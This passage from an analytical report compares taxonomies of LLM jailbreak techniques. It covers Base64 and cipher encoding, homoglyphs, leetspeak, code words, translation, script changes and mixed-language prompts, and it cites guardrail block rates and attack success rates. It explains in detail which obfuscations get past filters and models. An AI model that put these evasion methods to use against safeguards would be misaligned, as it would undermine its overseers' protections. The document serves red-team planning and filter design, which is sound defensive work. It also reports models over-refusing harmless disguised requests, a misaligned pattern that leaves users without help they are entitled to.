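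Many of these cells will stay empty. If the chatbot has no tool for cancelling loans, 45 of them are impossible. Gradual escalation needs a conversation, so it can't come from a document or catalogue record that the chatbot reads once, which rules out another 18 and leaves 117. Some of those are hardly worth testing, such as Base64 in a catalogue record when no filter checks the catalogue and the model already follows plain-text instructions there. The team should write down why each cell is empty, because a later reader may otherwise mistake an untested combination for an impossible one.

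The team might spend its time on the combinations that would do the most damage, or on those that real attackers already use. To search more widely, it could borrow pairwise testing from software engineering, which means choosing tests so that every possible pair of options occurs together at least once. In this example, 15 tests are enough:

| Technique | Forbidden word | System prompt | Library's bill |
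|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | No evasion, chat | Base64, document | Split text, catalogue |
| Role play | Base64, catalogue | Split text, chat | No evasion, document |
| Claimed authority | Split text, document | No evasion, catalogue | Base64, chat |
| Forged conversation history | No evasion, document | Base64, chat | Split text, catalogue |
| Gradual escalation | Split text, chat | No evasion, chat | Base64, chat |

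Base64, for instance, occurs with every technique, every intent and every point of entry. No smaller set would work, because there are 15 pairings of technique and intent, and each attempt covers only one. But the set will miss a weakness that appears only when three particular options are combined, unless that combination happens to be in the table. One attempt per cell can't give a success rate, so the team would use the first results to decide where to make more attempts.

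### One record under three schemes

Suppose a garden shop's chatbot has a standing instruction never to print the word "turnip", but no filters. In the chat window, a tester types a Base64 string that decodes to a polite request to print the word, and the chatbot prints it. Here is one reasonable way to code the attack under Arcanum, Lasso and 0DIN.

| | Arcanum | Lasso | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
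| Intent | Jailbreaking safety controls (nearest fit) | Jailbreak (nearest fit) | No list |
| Technique | Direct prompt injection, or blank | Encoding-based obfuscation: standardised encoding schemes | Language: Code and Encode: Base64 |
| Evasion | Base64 | No list | No list |
| Point of entry | Chat | No list | No list |

All three schemes have a label for the encoding, and the labels mostly translate. Anyone who has 0DIN's label can assign Lasso's, because Saban lists Base64 among the standardised encoding schemes. Lasso's label isn't enough to assign 0DIN's, because it also covers hexadecimal and several other encodings. The broader categories don't match. 0DIN's "Code and Encode" includes fake end-of-message markers and "chaff", random characters inserted into sensitive words. Neither requires the model to decode anything, so neither fits Lasso's encoding family.

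The intent is harder to classify. The shop's ban on turnips is an operator's instruction, not a safety rule, so the "jailbreak" intent in Arcanum and Lasso fits only loosely. Rao and colleagues would probably have called it goal hijacking, since the attacker wanted a fixed phrase. In HiddenLayer's list of objectives, task redirection seems closest. An analyst who has only 0DIN's label can't assign any of these intents, because people use Base64 for many purposes.

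If the decoded message asked for the system prompt instead, the intent would change under Arcanum and Lasso. If the tester put the Base64 string in a product review that the chatbot summarises, the point of entry would change under Arcanum. Lasso has no list of entry points, but an analyst might well add "instruction smuggling" as a second technique. 0DIN's label would stay the same in both cases, so a team that used only that label would record the original attack and both variants identically.

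Cross-references between schemes can't fully solve this. Most of Arcanum's entries list the names other frameworks use for the same thing, and according to Executive Offense, these lists cover OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST. Such a list can match "Base64" to another name for Base64, but it can't supply a point of entry that nobody recorded. A team that expects to change schemes should therefore keep the original prompt and a description of the system under test along with the labels.

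### Is Base64 a technique or an evasion?

Haddix classifies Base64 as an evasion, while Saban classifies it as a technique. The disagreement is partly about words, because Saban defines "technique" broadly enough to include evasions. Under Haddix's narrower definitions, the classification depends on the factual question of whether Base64 works on the model or on a filter.

In the turnip record it can't have worked on a filter, because there wasn't one. It may not have worked on the model either, since the chatbot might have printed the word for anyone who asked in plain English. The tester has to send the plain request as well to find out. If the shop then adds an input filter that blocks the word "turnip", the tester can send both versions with the filter on and with it off, several times each because a model's answers vary. There are four main results to look for:

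- With the filter off, the model obeys the plain request about as often as the encoded one. Base64 has no effect on the model.
- With the filter off, the model refuses the plain request and obeys the encoded one. Base64 works on the model, which makes it a technique in Haddix's sense.
- With the filter on, the filter blocks the plain request and passes the encoded one. Base64 works on the filter, which makes it an evasion.
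- The encoded request gets past both the filter and the model's refusal, when the plain request would have got past neither. Base64 is then both.

The string is the same in each case and only the defence differs, which is why researchers explain the success of encoding differently. Wei and colleagues attribute it to a gap in the model's safety training. Rao and colleagues describe encoding as a way to bypass content filters, and Hong and colleagues point to the difference between what a model can understand and what a filter checks on the surface.

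Like encoding, poetry and Crescendo can each serve as both a technique and an evasion. Arcanum lists "adversarial poetry" as an evasion because verse can get a request past filters, but a poem can also change how the model interprets the request. Rao and colleagues put an earlier poem attack in both their orthographic and pragmatic classes. Arcanum lists Crescendo as a technique, but it can also evade a filter. Hong and colleagues note that checking one turn at a time is insufficient against Crescendo because the attack builds up over the conversation.

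MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders attack conventional computer systems, handles this by separating "techniques", which are an attacker's methods, from "tactics", which are the goals they serve. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017) describes one technique, and its examples include malware whose commands are in Base64. ATT&CK lists this technique under a tactic called Stealth, so obfuscation and the goal of hiding have separate labels. An earlier version had a tactic called Defense Evasion, which also included techniques from other tactics if they helped to subvert defences. MITRE's entry for jailbreaks of language models likewise connects one technique to several goals, since an attacker may jailbreak a model to evade its guardrails or to gain privileges such as the use of tools.

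A red team could do the same by listing Base64 once, as a technique, and recording separately which defence it defeated in each test. This would lose little of what Arcanum offers, because a tester could still search for every technique that has beaten a filter, including Crescendo if it had done so. Arcanum's separate list of evasions is still convenient for planning, since a tester facing a filter can go straight to it for ideas.

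The extra field requires evidence that many testers can't get. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot from outside usually can't switch off its filters, and may not know whether it has any. If a plain request fails and the same request in Base64 succeeds, the tester knows that the encoding made a difference but often can't tell which defence it defeated. The right entry is then "unknown", but Arcanum's division doesn't allow for that because it lists Base64 as an evasion before anyone has run the test.

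## Obfuscation and character encoding

Obfuscation is any change to a text's form that hides its meaning from some readers while others can still recover it. Character encoding, such as Base64, is obfuscation that rewrites text by a reversible rule, so readers must decode it to understand it. (Programmers also use "character encoding" for the ordinary storage of letters as numbers, which hides nothing.) A misspelling such as "helo" is obfuscation but not encoding, because no rule recovers the original, which might have been "hello", "help" or "halo".

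### Four ways to disguise "hello"

Disguises differ in what a reader has to do to recover the text, and therefore in what a filter needs.

| What the reader has to do | "hello" in disguise | What a filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate noise | helo; h e l l o | Spelling correction; removal of spaces |
| See through look-alikes | hеllo, with a Cyrillic "е"; ｈｅｌｌｏ, in fullwidth letters | A table of look-alikes; Unicode normalisation |
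| Apply a public rule | Base64: aGVsbG8=; hexadecimal: 68 65 6c 6c 6f; ROT13: uryyb | A decoder for that rule |
| Apply a rule given in the prompt | 4 9 2 2 7, with a key: 4 is h, 9 is e, 2 is l, 7 is o | The ability to read the key and use it |

The code points of "hello" are 104, 101, 108, 108 and 111. As with "banana", an exact-match filter misses every disguised version.

Hexadecimal writes each character's code point in base 16, so "h", which is code point 104, becomes 68 (6 × 16 + 8 = 104). ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. Base64 splits the text's bits into groups of six and writes each group as one of 64 characters. In "hello", the first three letters take up 24 bits, which form four groups with the values 26, 6, 21 and 44, written as a, G, V and s. The last two letters become b, G and 8, followed by an equals sign as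 padding.

A filter could handle ROT13 by adding "uryyb", the encoded form of "hello", to its word list. That doesn't work for Base64, because a word's encoding depends on its position in the message. "hello" alone becomes "aGVsbG8=", but "Say hello" becomes "U2F5IGhlbGxv", which doesn't contain "aGVsbG8". The filter has to decode the message before searching it.

### Restoring the text before filtering

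Cleaning up noise is easy but causes mistakes. A filter that deletes spaces will find "hello" in "h e l l o", but also in "the Lloyds branch".

The usual tool for handling look-alikes is Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent characters to a single form. The Unicode Consortium defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "Å" as one code point or as an "A" followed by a ring. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers stylistic variants. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, shows that the two looser forms of normalisation, NFKC and NFKD, turn a blackletter "𝔗" into a plain "T". They also convert fullwidth letters, the wide Latin letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters, to ordinary ones.

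Neither form changes the Cyrillic "е". *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode treats such look-alikes, called homoglyphs, as different characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested homoglyphs on a detector of AI-written text. They fooled it 41% of the time, both before and after NFKC normalisation. The researchers then added a table that replaced common look-alikes with Latin letters.

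*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI-written text, also uses such a table. Cleaning the text during detection helped, but cleaning the training data as well removed the disguised examples the detector could have learned from. Neither study tested guardrails, but a guardrail that compares code points has the same problem.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) comes with a list that maps characters to others that look like them. It covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The list is meant for detecting suspicious text, not rewriting it. A filter that replaced every listed character would put Latin letters into genuine Russian words. Matching by appearance can also produce the wrong letter, since the long "ſ" of old printing looks like an "f" but NFKC normalization correctly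 converts it to an "s". A filter is therefore safer if it searches both the original text and a cleaned copy.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which examines attacks on AI agents that make payments, includes a scanner that needed an added decoding step to catch Base64 but not to catch homoglyphs or fullwidth letters. If an attacker applies several encodings in turn, the scanner would have to decode repeatedly until nothing changed, checking the text each time. For example, dXJ5eWI= decodes from Base64 to "uryyb", which is still in ROT13. ROT13 has no distinctive format, so a program can't identify it from the letters alone. It has to apply ROT13 decoding and check whether the result looks like a language.

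*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a layer like this in front of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guardrail. The layer tries Base64 first. If that fails, and the text isn't in the one foreign language it can translate, it tries every Caesar cipher (the alphabet shifts that include ROT13) until a language detector recognises English. This adds about 38 milliseconds per prompt, nearly all of it for the Caesar ciphers. The layer stops after one successful decoding, so dXJ5eWI= would reach the guardrail as "uryyb", still in ROT13.

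The full system blocked 98.74% of Base64 attacks and 84.91% of Caesar cipher attacks, while Llama Guard alone blocked 2.55% and 4.84%. But Yang and colleagues had also trained the guardrail further on examples of the same attacks. Across all ten attack types in the study, Llama Guard alone blocked 57.65%. The rate rose to 76.23% with only the decoders added, 92.31% with only the training, and 94.05% with both.

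The training result is harder to trust than the decoding result. Every training example was an attack labeled "unsafe", and the harmless prompts in the test were all in plain text, so a guardrail that had only learned to block anything resembling Base64 would have scored just as well. Decoding avoids this problem because the guardrail classifies the prompt after it has been converted to ordinary English.

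A filter can't have a decoder for an encoding that an attacker invents for a single message, but it can still detect that the text is unusual. *Broken-Token* (2025) does this by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. The result is lower for encoded text because its tokens are shorter. With the tokenizers of four model families, this test distinguished Base64 from ordinary text with at least 99.4% accuracy. It doesn't measure what the text means, however, so it would also flag a message from a programmer who pasted in a Base64 image and asked why it wouldn't load.

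### Which readers can decode what

A model can't carry out an obfuscated request that it can't decode. Better decoding removes this accidental protection and can expose the gap in safety training that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. The Base64 attack succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the most capable models in the study, and at most 15% of the time on the other seven. Chu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models were more vulnerable because they could process encoded text and rare languages.

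However, when asked directly, GPT-4 answered 38% of the forbidden questions and DeepSeek-V3 answered 49%. Base64 therefore raised the rate by 11 percentage points on GPT-4 but did not raise it on DeepSeek-V3, and on all seven weaker models it did worse than asking directly. The direct rates were high partly because the questions included topics that models discuss readily, such as political campaigning. Even so, the results show that weak decoding protects a model, but give little sign that strong decoding made these models much easier to attack than they already were.

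A model's ability to decode a message also helps defenders, because detectors that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity can find little when the model doesn't understand the message. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested such detectors on Llama 3.1. On five ciphers that the model couldn't interpret, they scored about 60%, where guessing would score 50%.

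Whether people, models or filters read altered text best varies from case to case. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that models partly understood texts too scrambled for people to read. But small changes can also cause models to make errors. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making harmless changes to test questions, notes that typos break familiar words into tokens that rarely appear together in a model's training data. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports a look-alike of the digit 7 that people read easily but most popular models failed to recognise.

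Guardrails that are language models have an uneven record. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 disguises, with a line naming the disguise. Here is how many of the 100 requests each guardrail blocked for some of the disguises.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Homoglyphs | 92 | 75 |
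| Fullwidth letters | 85 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 2 | 0 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Hexadecimal | 0 | 0 |

The guardrails handled most obfuscation that leaves the words roughly readable, but they almost never blocked text that needed decoding. The exception was WildGuard, which blocked no text written in fullwidth letters. This is probably easy to fix, since NFKC normalization would restore the plain letters before WildGuard received them.

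A guardrail may let a harmful encoded request through because it can't decode the text, or because it decodes the text but wrongly classifies the request as safe. Decoding the text beforehand would fix the first problem, and more safety training would fix the second. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful plain-text requests from a guardrail's internal activity, then applied it to the guardrail's activity on encoded requests.

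At first, the classifier seemed to show that Llama Guard recognised 77% of the harmful requests in one Caesar cipher but blocked none. But Llama Guard's base model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the classifier was probably responding to surface features. With stricter controls, the method was inconclusive for every true cipher. The only clear cases of a guardrail reading a request and allowing it involved invisible characters, and made up 7 or 8 of every 100 requests.

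High block rates also need to be checked against harmless requests. In the homoglyph test, Llama Guard blocked 39 of 100 harmless requests and WildGuard blocked 23. Chat models can wrongly refuse far more. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in plain text, but 99% of both in homoglyphs. The model was reacting mostly to the announcement of an encoding, since it refused 83% of harmless requests even when the surrounding message announced one but the text stayed plain. Qwen2.5 7B could still partly tell harmful from harmless requests in homoglyphs, refusing 91% and 30% respectively.

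### Where the taxonomies put encoding

The main taxonomies group these disguises quite differently. Here is the closest label in each for four versions of "hello".

| | Spaced letters | Cyrillic "е" | Base64 | Key in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Formatting manipulation | Formatting manipulation | Encoding: standardised | Encoding: custom substitution |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Token splitting | Surface obfuscation or linguistic encoding | Linguistic encoding | Linguistic encoding |
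| 0DIN | Chaff | Unicode | Base64 | Other Encoding |
| JailbreakRadar | Obfuscation-based | Obfuscation-based | Obfuscation-based | Obfuscation-based |

In the Lasso taxonomy, Saban separates formatting changes, which leave text readable, from encodings, which make it opaque until someone decodes it. This division is useful to people who build filters because it shows which attacks call for a decoder. The line between standard and custom encodings is less clear. Standard encodings are formats for storing or sending data, while custom ones use rules that the attacker defines. But Saban's custom examples include A=1, B=2, which is a widely known rule. ROT13 is also well known but isn't a data format, so two labellers could reasonably disagree about it. Asking whether the prompt has to supply the rule would settle both cases, because a rule that the attacker relies on the reader to know, such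 as ROT13, is public.

Giarrusso and colleagues classify Base64 as "linguistic encoding", together with emojis, alternative scripts and languages with little training text. This grouping highlights that safety training may cover all of these forms poorly, but it obscures the difference in remedy, since a Base64 decoder takes only a few lines of code, far fewer than a translator. They do give the languages with little training text a separate label within the group.

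Their taxonomy also lists homoglyphs under "surface obfuscation" and Cyrillic look-alikes under "linguistic encoding", so a Cyrillic "е" in "hello" fits both categories. Attacks in the encoding and obfuscation family as a whole succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations, the lowest rate of the seven families. That figure can't show whether the small Italian model resisted these attacks or failed to decode some of them.

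0DIN has separate labels for Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse code, which makes it easy to see whether a model handles one better than another. The broader strategy that contains them, *Code and Encode*, is less informative because it mixes encodings with forms that need no decoding, such as requests written in the database language SQL. 0DIN's *Other Encoding* describes a catch-all label for both obscure public schemes and rules that an attacker has made up. A rise in invented rules, which decoders can't undo, would therefore look the same as a rise in obscure public schemes.

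JailbreakRadar has six categories, based mainly on how the attacker produces the prompt:

- Human-based attacks reuse prompts that people have shared online.
- Obfuscation-based attacks disguise the question.
- Heuristic-based attacks use a search method, such as random mutation, to improve an existing prompt.
- Feedback-based attacks revise the prompt in response to scores or information from inside the model.
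- Fine-tuning-based attacks use a language model that the attacker has trained to write jailbreaks.
- Generation-parameter-based attacks leave the question alone and change settings such as how randomly the model picks words.

The obfuscation category differs from the others because it describes what the prompt looks like rather than where it came from. An attack that used a misspelling found by a search program would therefore fit two categories.

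The category contains four attacks, which are Base64, Base64 combined with other tricks, translation into Zulu, and DrAttack, which Chu and colleagues describe as using harmless-looking synonyms. Average success across the nine models ranged from 16% for Base64 to 63% for DrAttack. Grouping the attacks lets a reader compare disguise with automated search, but a group average would not represent any single attack well. Chu and colleagues found that DrAttack worked fairly well on most models, while the others tended to work only on particular, often stronger ones. This may be because synonyms require no decoding.

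### Leetspeak, emojis, synonyms and code words

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, as in "h3llo". Saban groups it with homoglyphs as a formatting change, which is right for simple cases. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on the gaming platform, describes a range from easy forms such as "n00b" to dense ones that are much harder to read. It also reports "d8ing" for "dating", which works by sound, since an 8 looks nothing like "at". A reader has to say it aloud, so "d8ing" is closer to a public rule than to a look-alike. To tell the two apart, labellers could check whether each symbol resembles the letter it replaces.

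Leetspeak is also awkward to reverse, because digits have ordinary uses. A filter that changes every 1 to "l" and every 0 to "o" turns "room 101" into "room lol".

Emojis can serve at least three purposes. In "he🍎llo" the apple is noise, and a filter can delete it. In "say 👋 to Grandma" the hand replaces a word, so deleting it would lose the meaning. If the prompt defines 🍎 as "h", the emoji is part of a substitution code. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "stuffing", where emojis are scattered through text, and "chaining", where sequences of emojis carry the meaning themselves.

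The waving hand emoji could mean "hello" or "goodbye", and the reader has to interpret it because no decoder can settle which. This means it isn't a character encoding, although Giarrusso and colleagues list emojis beside Base64. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) describes models treating emojis in much the same way. Its researchers replaced sensitive words with emojis and found that models tended to explain the emojis at length, so they added an instruction to answer directly and briefly. Their results therefore reflect that instruction as well as the emojis.

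It seems better to classify synonyms as rewording than as one of the four kinds of obfuscation. "Greetings" gets past a filter that matches the word "hello", but anyone who knows English can understand it without decoding anything. If getting past a filter were enough to count as obfuscation, almost any paraphrase would qualify, provided the filter was crude enough. The remedy is different too, because there is nothing to decode and the filter has to assess what a sentence means. Giarrusso and colleagues keep synonyms within their obfuscation family but label them "semantic rewriting", so an analyst can still separate them, which isn't possible with JailbreakRadar's single category.

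Code words look like synonyms but work like a cipher. Suppose a message says that "teapot" means "hello" and then asks the model to say "teapot" to Grandma. The reader has to apply a rule given in the prompt, so Saban lists such substitutions under custom encoding. A test that counts characters per token wouldn't flag this message, because every word is ordinary English. If the key came several messages earlier, a filter that checks only the latest message would miss the substitution too, because the remark about a teapot looks harmless without the key.

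Established slang needs no key. In Cockney rhyming slang, "apples and pears" means "stairs", and a model may well know this from its pretraining. The meaning is public but can't be worked out from the words, so a filter would need a slang dictionary instead of a decoder. A labeller who had never heard the phrase would think it referred to fruit and record no obfuscation.

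## Attacks that change or mix languages

As an attack label, "language confusion" means using translation, mixed languages or a change of script to get past safeguards. The label describes the prompt and doesn't imply that the model is confused. Most of these attacks work only if the model understands the language fairly well.

Elsewhere, the same phrase means a model's failure to answer in the language the user wants, which can happen without any attack. For example, a user might ask in Korean for a soup recipe and get it in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tested for this failure in 15 languages and found that even the strongest models sometimes used the wrong one. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with the term and explains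 that the unwanted language can appear in a whole response, a line or a single word.

Both meanings can apply to the same test. *IndicJR* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in South Asian languages, found that models responded to some harmless prompts in Indian languages with refusals in English. A red team that filed those refusals under "language confusion" would be grouping an output fault with an attack method.

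### Five attacks and what they assume

Each kind of language attack exploits a different assumption about the safeguard. The examples below all use the same harmless request, to sing Grandma a song.

| Attack | Harmless example | Assumption it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into a low-resource language | Mwimbie bibi wimbo (Kiswahili) | Refusals learned in English carry over to every language the model knows |
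| Switching partway | Greet Grandma. Kisha mwimbie wimbo. | The opening shows which language the filter has to handle |
| Mixing within a sentence | Sing bibi a wimbo | The revealing words are in the language of the filter's word list |
| Changing the script | Spoy babushke pesnyu (Russian in Latin letters) | People write each language in its usual script |
| Using a translation task as the frame | Translate into Kiswahili: "Sing Grandma a song" | Text to be translated is only data |

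Translation into a low-resource language, one with little text for models to learn from, is a standard example of mismatched generalization in safety training. Mixing languages can also defeat keyword filters, a much simpler safeguard. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for mixed-language text, attributes the success of mixed-language attacks to these filters matching fewer of their listed words.

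Saban defines the script attack as writing instructions in a non-Latin script, such as Chinese or Arabic. An ordinary Chinese translation would fit both this label and the translation label, because Chinese is normally written in Chinese characters. A narrower category would be transliteration, which means writing a language in a script other than its usual one.

The translation frame may belong with other ways of framing a request rather than with language attacks. Saban explains that a request to translate can lead a model to treat harmful content as material to transform, even when the text is already in English. A tester could check this by replacing "translate this" with "correct the spelling of this". If the attack still worked, it would not depend on the change of language.

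### Translation from MultiJail to newer models

The best-known early test of translation as a jailbreak is MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' dataset of 314 harmful English prompts and their translations into nine other languages, including Italian, Bengali and Kiswahili. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that unsafe answers in Deng and colleagues' tests were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. According to *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), Deng and colleagues also showed that further training could reduce the problem.

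In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) repeated the test on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They translated MultiJail's prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and kept the 47 prompts with the best translations. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues found for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023. However, that figure probably comes from the subset of Deng and colleagues' tests that added a separate jailbreak instruction. If so, the decline for translation alone would be much smaller.

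Longer conversations worked far better, but not because of the change of language. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 multi-turn jailbreaks and got harmful results in 73% of conversations in English, 62% in Kiswahili and 46% in isiXhosa. Fluent speakers then attacked three of the models by hand and did better in every language. Marx and Dunaiski concluded that translation quality was the critical factor, but the rate in English, which needed no translation, rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu. The speakers could adapt to the model's replies, which may explain much of the gain.

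*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of newer models. It covers seven African languages and combines translations of 100 standard harmful prompts, versions of those prompts adapted to African settings, and 343 prompts written for the benchmark. GPT-4.1 sorted the models' responses into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which neither refuse nor do what the prompt asked. The table gives percentages for English and the average of six African languages.

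| Model | Harmful (English → African) | Refused (English → African) | Deflected (English → African) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 → 2.4 | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 → 17.2 | 78.1 → 62.7 | 6.1 → 20.1 |

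On average, changing the language mostly replaced refusals with deflections and barely increased harmful answers. Akinode and colleagues interpret deflections mainly as failures to understand the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the English prompts, which it presumably understood. Some deflections may be evasive answers that serve the same purpose as a refusal.

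Individual models also differed widely from the averages. On the directly translated prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model from the same company, went from 2% to 7%. An operator who tested the larger model and then switched to the cheaper one could introduce a serious weakness that English tests wouldn't reveal.

Even these figures may be too low, because the judge, GPT-4.1, was unreliable. Its verdicts matched the majority of three native speakers on 80% of answers in Kiswahili, but only 57% in Amharic. In a sample of 50 prompts per language, the speakers judged 26% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful. That is far above the 9% reported for the full set, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

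Safeguards can also be weak in high-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that only about half of at least one model's responses to jailbreaks were acceptable in Japanese and Korean, as well as in Kiswahili. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that four models ranked differently by vulnerability in US English than in Mexican Spanish. The safest model in an English test may therefore be a poor choice for Spanish speakers.

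### Mixed languages and changed scripts

Ifebi and colleagues compared several kinds of language attack using the same requests. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless counterpart and altered both in four ways across 18 languages. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse, older models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than current leading models.

Changing the script had the largest effect. Harmful requests in Hindi succeeded against Llama 15% of the time in the usual script and 99% in Latin letters. Korean requests succeeded against Aya 14% of the time in the Korean alphabet and 98% in Latin letters. Al Ghanim and colleagues had found a similar weakness with Arabic in 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet resisted harmful requests in standard Arabic but answered some of them when they were written in Latin letters or in Arabizi, an informal spelling used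 in online chat that replaces some Arabic sounds with digits, as in "mar7aba" for "hello".

Ifebi and colleagues' percentages should be read with caution because they counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, provided it passed basic checks such as being in a plausible language. Even a fluent answer to the wrong question would count. In TukaBench, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers at about the same rate in English (40%) and the African languages (38%), but its deflections rose from 4% to 44%. Ifebi and colleagues' rule would have counted those deflections as successes, so the success rate would have appeared to rise from 44% to 82%.

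In the script results, the success rate against Qwen2.5 fell from 75% for ordinary Yoruba to 0% for Yoruba converted to Latin letters. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should change little. It probably altered more than the script.

Ifebi and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. In all but the lowest-resource languages, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even in languages where the model often complied. They concluded that the models often registered the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. If so, developers need to strengthen the connection between recognising harm and refusing. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than guessing when it used activity from the models' later stages, so the models may first need to learn those languages better. This evidence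 is only suggestive, because a classifier can respond to superficial features of a prompt, as one apparently did in the Caesar cipher tests on Llama Guard.

Tests of mixed-language prompts give conflicting results, partly because researchers mix languages in different ways. Song and colleagues translated individual words at random into different languages, and Marx and Dunaiski report that this produced harmful answers 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40% on GPT-4. Ifebi and colleagues translated only the words that distinguished each harmful prompt from its harmless counterpart and left the rest in English. This succeeded against Llama 82% of the time with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu. Akinode and colleagues had bilingual speakers correct mixed sentences until they sounded natural. These prompts led to fewer deflections than prompts entirely in an African language, and their average success rate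 was 1 to 8 percentage points lower on each of six models.

The label "mixed language" covers both ordinary bilingual speech and prompts that switch languages to hide exactly the words a filter would look for. A labeller could separate the two by recording whether the sensitive words are the ones in another language.

Researchers have less evidence about attacks that switch languages partway through. In one related method, the "sandwich" attack, a harmful question in one low-resource language sits between harmless questions in others. Marx and Dunaiski report that it succeeded half the time against the leading models of 2024. Since the attack combines translation, switching and distraction, we can't tell from that figure how much the switching contributed.

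### Is translation a kind of encoding?

Translation and Base64 both change the form of a request and keep its meaning, and Giarrusso and colleagues group them under "linguistic encoding". Unlike Base64, translation has no exact inverse. Kiswahili uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so "she sings" may come back as "he sings" when translated into Kiswahili and back. Marx and Dunaiski translated their prompts into each language and back, then measured the overlap with the original wording on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.67 for Afrikaans and 0.48 for isiXhosa.

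Losses in translation can affect an attack. Ifebi and colleagues translated prompts from English into another language, back into English, and into the other language again. With Hindi, the extra round trip raised the success rate against Llama from 15% to 48%. An extra round trip through Base64 would not have changed the prompt. A filter that translates prompts into English before checking them also checks an altered request, whereas a filter that decodes Base64 checks the original.

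A model also learns a language from text people wrote in it, including jokes, insults and local names with no exact English equivalent. Akinode and colleagues found that prompts adapted to African settings generally drew more harmful answers than direct translations. This was true in English too, so part of the effect came from the content rather than the language. Still, a red team that only translates English prompts will miss requests that only a local speaker would think of.

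Translation should therefore have its own category. Transliteration is closer to encoding because it replaces letters by rule, but many transliteration systems lose information, and people write ordinary messages in Hindi and Arabic using Latin letters.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of filters, treats low-resource languages as a separate technique from encoding. It leaves out translations into high-resource languages because safety training in those languages is extensive and such prompts were unlikely to challenge a filter. This is a reasonable way to reduce the number of tests, but the results for Japanese and Korean suggest that the assumption doesn't hold for every model.

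Sources also differ on which languages count as low-resource. Under the rule that Marx and Dunaiski took from Deng and colleagues, a language is low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Kiswahili is far below that threshold, but Ifebi and colleagues put it in the third of four tiers, alongside Hindi, and it is the best-resourced of the seven African languages in TukaBench. One of BELLS-O's examples of a low-resource prompt is in Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers.

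HiddenLayer's taxonomy avoids some of this difficulty. Lu changed "Language Blindspotting" from a separate technique to a subtype of "Translated Language". Judging by its name, blindspotting means choosing a language that the safeguards handle badly. Which languages those are depends on the safeguards and can change when they are updated. The broader label applies to a translation into any language, so it stays correct after an update, and test results can show later whether the language was a blind spot.

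### When ordinary speakers look like attackers

Treating a language as a sign of attack penalises the people who speak it. Ordinary requests rarely need Base64, but a Yoruba speaker may have no better way to ask than in Yoruba. Sentences that mix languages aren't suspicious either, since many bilingual people talk that way every day.

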